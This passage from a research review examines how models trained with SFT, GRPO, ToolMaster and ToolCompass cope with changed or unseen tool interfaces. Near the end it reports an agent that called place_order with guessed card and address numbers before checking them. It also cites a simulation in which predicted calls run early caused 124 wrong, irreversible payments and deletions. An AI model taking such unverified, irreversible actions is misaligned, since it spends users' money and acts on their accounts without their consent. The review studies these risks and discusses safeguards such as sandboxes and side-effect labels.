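Mixed SFT fixed the model's failures on the hard variants but lowered scores on several that it could already use, including the native schema. One cause is that the training requests were short and came from templates, unlike the long, conversational test requests. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 2,000 training requests in a conversational style and kept the same calls, average success over ten variants in unseen domains rose from 0.47 to 0.70. Wording mattered more than the number of examples, since training on 500 conversational examples gave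 an average of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for 4,000 templated ones.

Wording can't fully explain the drop in performance after SFT, because GRPO used the same templated requests and caused no drop. The rest may come from how GRPO works. GRPO gives no training signal when every attempt at a request earns the same reward, so a variant the model already handles well has little effect on its weights. SFT trains the model towards the program's version of the calls whether or not the model's own would have worked.

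SFT was also unstable. Across four runs on the seven-schema mixture, the final native score ranged from 0.42 to 0.84, so the average loss of 0.08 is a poor guide to the result of any one run. The loss may be smaller for models with more to learn. On Qwen2.5-7B, mixed SFT raised scores on every variant the researchers evaluated, including the native schema, where the score rose from 0.54 to 0.78.

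RL can also make a model worse. RL training on transactions alone, with no limit on how far the model could change, cut its score on reference resolution from 0.77 to 0.63. SFT alone beat RL alone by 39.6 points on a separate set of generated airline tasks, but trailed it by 9.7 points on the airline part of τ²-bench. RL's advantage on the synthetic schemas therefore doesn't show that it is better in general.

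### Three conditions for a repair

Liu and colleagues conclude that RL repairs a variant under three conditions: the variant is in the training data, training has no KL penalty, and the environment rejects invalid calls. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are. Developers often use a small β to keep training stable.

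The evidence comes from earlier runs with a six-schema mixture that left out the native schema. These are success rates after RL:

| Training data | β | Other change | Fully merged | Transaction | Schema discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | n/a | None | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Mixed | 0 | None | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 0.01 | None | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Schema discovery only | 0.01 | None | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
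| Transaction only | 0 | None | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Transaction only | 0.01 | None | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Transaction only | 0.01 | Invalid calls run anyway | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Transaction only | 0.01 | Reward for exact success only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The second and third conditions apply mainly to schema discovery. Performance on merged tools recovered equally well with or without the penalty, and performance on the transaction variant recovered even when the environment ran invalid calls. Schema discovery is different because the untrained model almost never succeeds at it, so it has to change its behaviour a great deal, and even a small penalty seems to prevent that.

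One row doesn't fit the first condition. A model trained with the penalty on transactions alone reached 0.49 on schema discovery, while a model trained with the same penalty on schema discovery itself reached only 0.12. In both protocols, the model has to make a call, read the result and use it in the next call. The gain disappeared when the environment ran invalid calls instead of rejecting them. Rejections without an explanation worked as well as those with one, so the model was learning from the rejection itself and not from advice in the message. This is the study's best hint that a model can learn something general from trial and error, but it comes from single runs, and the same training data without the penalty gave only 0.20.

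### Where the gains stop

To measure transfer, the researchers trained another model by SFT on seven changes and tested it on changes they had held back.

| Changes in the test | Difference from the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|
| The seven trained changes | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New class-level structures, including schema discovery | +1.2 |
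| New operators | −2.4 |

A company that trains a model on a tool split into two ranges and later splits it into five can expect most of the benefit, but almost none if it reorganises its tools in a way the training never covered. The second estimate may be slightly too low, because SFT lowers scores on variants the model could already use, and that loss could hide a small gain.

The gains carried over much better to new domains. In the four unseen domains, the model trained with mixed RL kept 65% of its improvement on transactions and 71% on schema discovery, while the model trained with mixed SFT kept 43% and 67% of its own. So the model learns a calling convention it can apply to a calendar or a robot vacuum after training on ovens and thermostats.

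On the rewritten versions of existing benchmarks, the mixed RL model gained an average of 0.03 on the variants it had trained on and 0.003 on the others. Even the first gain is small, and results varied widely between the benchmarks behind it. With fully merged tools, recovery was 1.17 on τ²-bench's retail tasks, 0.71 on AutomationBench and 0.03 on BFCL. The model had learned the forms, since it followed the schema on at least 97% of simple one-step instructions for these benchmarks, but it still couldn't complete the longer tasks with them. Because these tests silently drop invalid calls, it also couldn't use anything it had learned about recovering from a rejection.

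*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. Its method trains on altered interfaces and adds a term that rewards consistent behaviour across versions of the same task. The method scored within about a point of plain training on several interfaces when tested on the kind of alteration used in training, and did better on alterations that training had not covered. The alterations in that study include near-duplicate tools, reordered lists and typos, which are much milder than merging a catalogue or adding a transaction protocol. Ordinary RL did not reduce the gap between original and altered interfaces there either. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the original interface by 9.6 points, but the gap grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points.

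Training on varied data need not reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained the same small model with GRPO on 16 kinds of altered examples. Accuracy on unaltered tasks was 0.638 for a model trained on clean data, 0.658 when about half the examples were altered, and 0.643 when all were. Each score has a margin of error of 0.065, so these differences are too small to separate the three models.

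### Trying a tool before relying on it

If nobody can list every future change, a model might do better to find out how a tool works when it first encounters the tool. ToolMaster, a method published in January 2026, trains models to do this in two stages.

1. A stronger model writes example solutions. Its prompt requires a plan, a phase in which it tests tools on sample inputs, and a revised strategy after any failure. A language model then filters the solutions, keeping only those that include planning, testing and self-correction, and the smaller model learns to imitate them through SFT.
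2. GRPO trains the smaller model on its own attempts. The reward has one part for the required format and one for a correct answer, as judged by another model.

One test question was how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The ToolMaster model first tried `extract_first_name` on the two names in the question to see what it returned. It then found the sibling (Tom Hood), extracted "Tom", counted the letters in both first names and correctly answered one. A model trained with ToolRL, a GRPO method without a testing phase, passed a nonexistent argument, `output_format`, to two different tools and eventually gave up.

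On StableToolBench, a more repeatable version of *ToolLLM*'s benchmark, the method brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 66.4%. When the example solutions went straight to the right calls, the score was 61.5%, so the trials and corrections added about 5 points. Without RL the score was 59.7%, and without SFT it was 58.5%, so each stage contributed more than the trial format did.

The developers also tested the model on ToolHop, a set of multi-step questions with its own tools. They used embeddings to sort these tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. ToolMaster called tools more successfully than the version trained without trials in all three groups, most clearly in the least and most similar ones. On tasks that needed tools from every group, the other version favoured familiar tools, whereas ToolMaster used the three groups about equally.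 ToolMaster's advantage in correct answers was larger when a question needed at least one unfamiliar tool.

This is good evidence that trials help with unfamiliar tools, but these tools are unfamiliar only in what they do. In one low-similarity pair, the first tool returns the first letter of a string and the second returns a random word with a given beginning. A model calls both the same way, with a name and a few arguments. The test doesn't include anything like a tool that needs a transaction.

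Trials also take extra calls. ToolMaster averaged 5.8 calls per task, compared with 3.6 for ToolRL and 2.7 for the untrained model.

Whether a habit taught by SFT survives RL depends on whether it leads to right answers. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, gave a model two image-analysis tools and trained it on examples with either one call or at least four. Under identical RL, the share of test questions on which the one-call model used a tool rose from 68% to 75%, while the share for the many-call model fell from 51% to 5%. In their simplified analysis, the share I of attempts that use a tool changes at the rate

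dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

where C is accuracy with tools and D is accuracy without them. Tool use grows only while C is greater than D. If the same holds for trial calls, RL will remove them wherever the training tools are so familiar that testing them gains nothing, and the model won't have the habit when it later meets a strange one.

### Steering the trials

GRPO gives every call in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt includes ten useless searches and still succeeds, training reinforces the searches along with everything else. Methods that score each call separately can reduce this waste, but they can also discourage useful exploration. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to change which tools a model tries without penalising exploration itself.

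They began by looking at the model's internal representation of each call, a list of numbers that the network computes as it writes. After GRPO, calls to the same app had similar representations even when they did different things. Calls that did the same thing in different apps, such as searching Amazon for a product and searching Spotify for a song, were far apart. ToolCompass adds a training term that pulls the second kind together:

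1. Before training, a language model assigns each tool to a function class, such as searching for items, creating an object or moving money. There are 14 classes for one benchmark and 9 for the other.
2. During training, a small added network turns the representation of each call into a vector z of length 1. Each class k has a prototype μₖ, also of length 1, that follows the average direction of its calls.
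3. The model receives a loss for calls that lie far from their own class's prototype, and another for classes that lie close together.

The probability that a call belongs to class k is

p(k | z) = exp(μₖ·z/τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ·z/τ)

with τ set to 0.4, and the first loss is the average of −log p for the correct class. Suppose there are three classes and a call has a similarity of 0.8 to its own prototype and 0.2 and 0 to the others. The three exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so p is 0.74 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the first similarity to 1 would cut the loss to 0.20. The full objective is

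L = L_GRPO + 0.02 × (L_var + 2·L_sep)

where L_var is the first loss and L_sep is the second. After training, the developers discard the added network and the prototypes, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

### Results on held-out tools

Fang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent controls by writing Python, and on FTRL, a set of questions with thousands of small tools. In AppWorld they held out Amazon and Gmail, which 417 test tasks require. In FTRL they held out the tools for five subject areas, including health and sport, which left 32 test questions that needed an unseen tool. The table covers only these tasks and questions. AppWorld scores are the percentage of tasks completed, and FTRL scores combine the share of questions solved with the share of useful calls.

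| Method | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 9B | FTRL, 4B | FTRL, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.8 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| MatchTIR (scores each call) | 54.0 | 58.3 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| ToolMaster | 57.6 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| LOOP (another RL method) | 59.0 | 67.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| ToolCompass | 64.8 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 |

The AppWorld results are more reliable than the FTRL results. On FTRL, 32 questions are too few for precise comparisons, and the researchers followed an earlier protocol that uses the test questions to choose training settings. The paper also gives no scores for Qwen3.5 before training, so the results show that ToolCompass is better than GRPO but not how much either method improves the model on unseen tools.

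ToolMaster was less than a point ahead of plain GRPO on AppWorld's unseen apps and 6 to 12 points behind it on FTRL's unseen tools, although it beat GRPO on FTRL's familiar ones. These results suggest that the benefit of learned trials depends heavily on the setting, but they don't refute ToolMaster's published results, since a rival team ran it on different models and tasks. PAFT's altered training records also did poorly when Fang and colleagues combined them with GRPO. The 4B model scored 51.6% on AppWorld's unseen apps, 5 points below GRPO alone.

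To see whether the trials had changed, the researchers used a language model to sort the calls on the unseen apps into necessary steps, useful trials and unproductive trials.

| Average per task | All calls | Useful trials | Unproductive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.6 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| MatchTIR | 20.9 | 4.2 | n/a |
| ToolCompass | 26.5 | 12.6 | 4.1 |

MatchTIR made the fewest calls, but it lost the useful trials and completed fewer tasks. ToolCompass made fewer calls than GRPO overall but more useful trials.

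In these main tests, the unseen tools belonged to function classes the model had seen in training. Fang and colleagues also ran a harder test on FTRL, holding out the calculating, analysing and identifying classes entirely. ToolCompass scored 60.4 and GRPO 56.7. The 3.7-point gain is about the same as on FTRL's unseen subject areas, so it doesn't seem to depend on familiar function classes.

### Whether experimenting gets past the limit

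In principle, a model that tests its tools has an advantage over one that has memorised seven interfaces. If the harbour office puts its tide tool behind a transaction, the model learns from the first failed call that something has changed, and it could work out the new procedure from a few more. The transaction-trained model's 0.49 on schema discovery is consistent with this.

But ToolMaster and ToolCompass both change the tools and keep the form of interaction. In AppWorld, the agent looks up an app's documentation and writes Python in both training and testing. Learning what `amazon.place_order` needs is a different problem from learning that all calls now go through one merged tool. Liu and colleagues' models could already retry after an error, but with merged tools many still failed to complete the task after the software rejected their calls. Schema discovery is harder still, because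 most failures there are wrong arguments that produce no error, so a trial call would appear to have worked.

Agents do seem to explore more when something changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through changing environments and found that they averaged 10.7 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.7 on the first task it affected and 11.2 by the fourth. Using what they find is another matter. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, added a command to AppWorld whose help text stated that it returned the complete solution to the task. Agents saw this text in over 90% of attempts and ran the command in fewer than 7%. (Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, which would make them less incurious than the figure suggests.)

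Narrow training made this worse. A model that Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned on AppWorld used the command in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the same model fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld model solved more tasks in a single attempt (44.2% versus 34.5%) but fewer in ten attempts (65.8% versus 69.0%), apparently because it kept trying similar solutions.

So there is no direct evidence yet that learned experimentation overcomes the limit Liu and colleagues found. None of these studies runs a fair test, which would train a model to try out tools under the native schema and a few variants, then give it a protocol it had never seen, with clear error messages and enough turns to learn from them.

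### When a trial call has real effects

In one recorded ToolCompass run, the agent had to buy earphones with the cheaper of two gift-wrapping options. It called `place_order` before looking up the user's payment cards or addresses, guessing 1 for both the card and the address. The call failed because those numbers didn't belong to the user, and the agent then found the right ones and completed the purchase. The language model that sorted the calls labelled the failed order a useful trial. If card 1 and address 1 had been valid, the same guess would have charged a card and sent a parcel to an address that nobody had checked.

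ToolMaster acknowledges this danger and recommends safeguards or a sandbox wherever tools can change data. Its reward depends only on the format and the final answer, so a model that sends a test email and then answers correctly loses no reward.

The simplest safeguard is to allow unrestricted trial and error only with tools that change nothing. *SPECMEM* (2026) tests a similar rule in simulation, for a system that saves time by running predicted tool calls before anyone has confirmed them. Running every predicted call led to 124 wrong and irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. Blocking early calls to any tool marked as having side effects reduced that number to zero and still let 214 harmless calls run early. Relying instead on the system's confidence in its predictions reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

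The zero depends on correct labels. As Kovalenko and Redchych note, MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory. They may also be least reliable just after a change, when a model has most reason to experiment, because a developer may have given a read-only tool write access and not yet updated its label.

Another approach is to make trials reversible. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents need to branch a machine's state, try a plan on one branch and undo it if it fails. This works for files and local databases, but it can't recall an email or a bank transfer. For those tools, the model would have to learn from the documentation or from a test version of the service that the owner provides.
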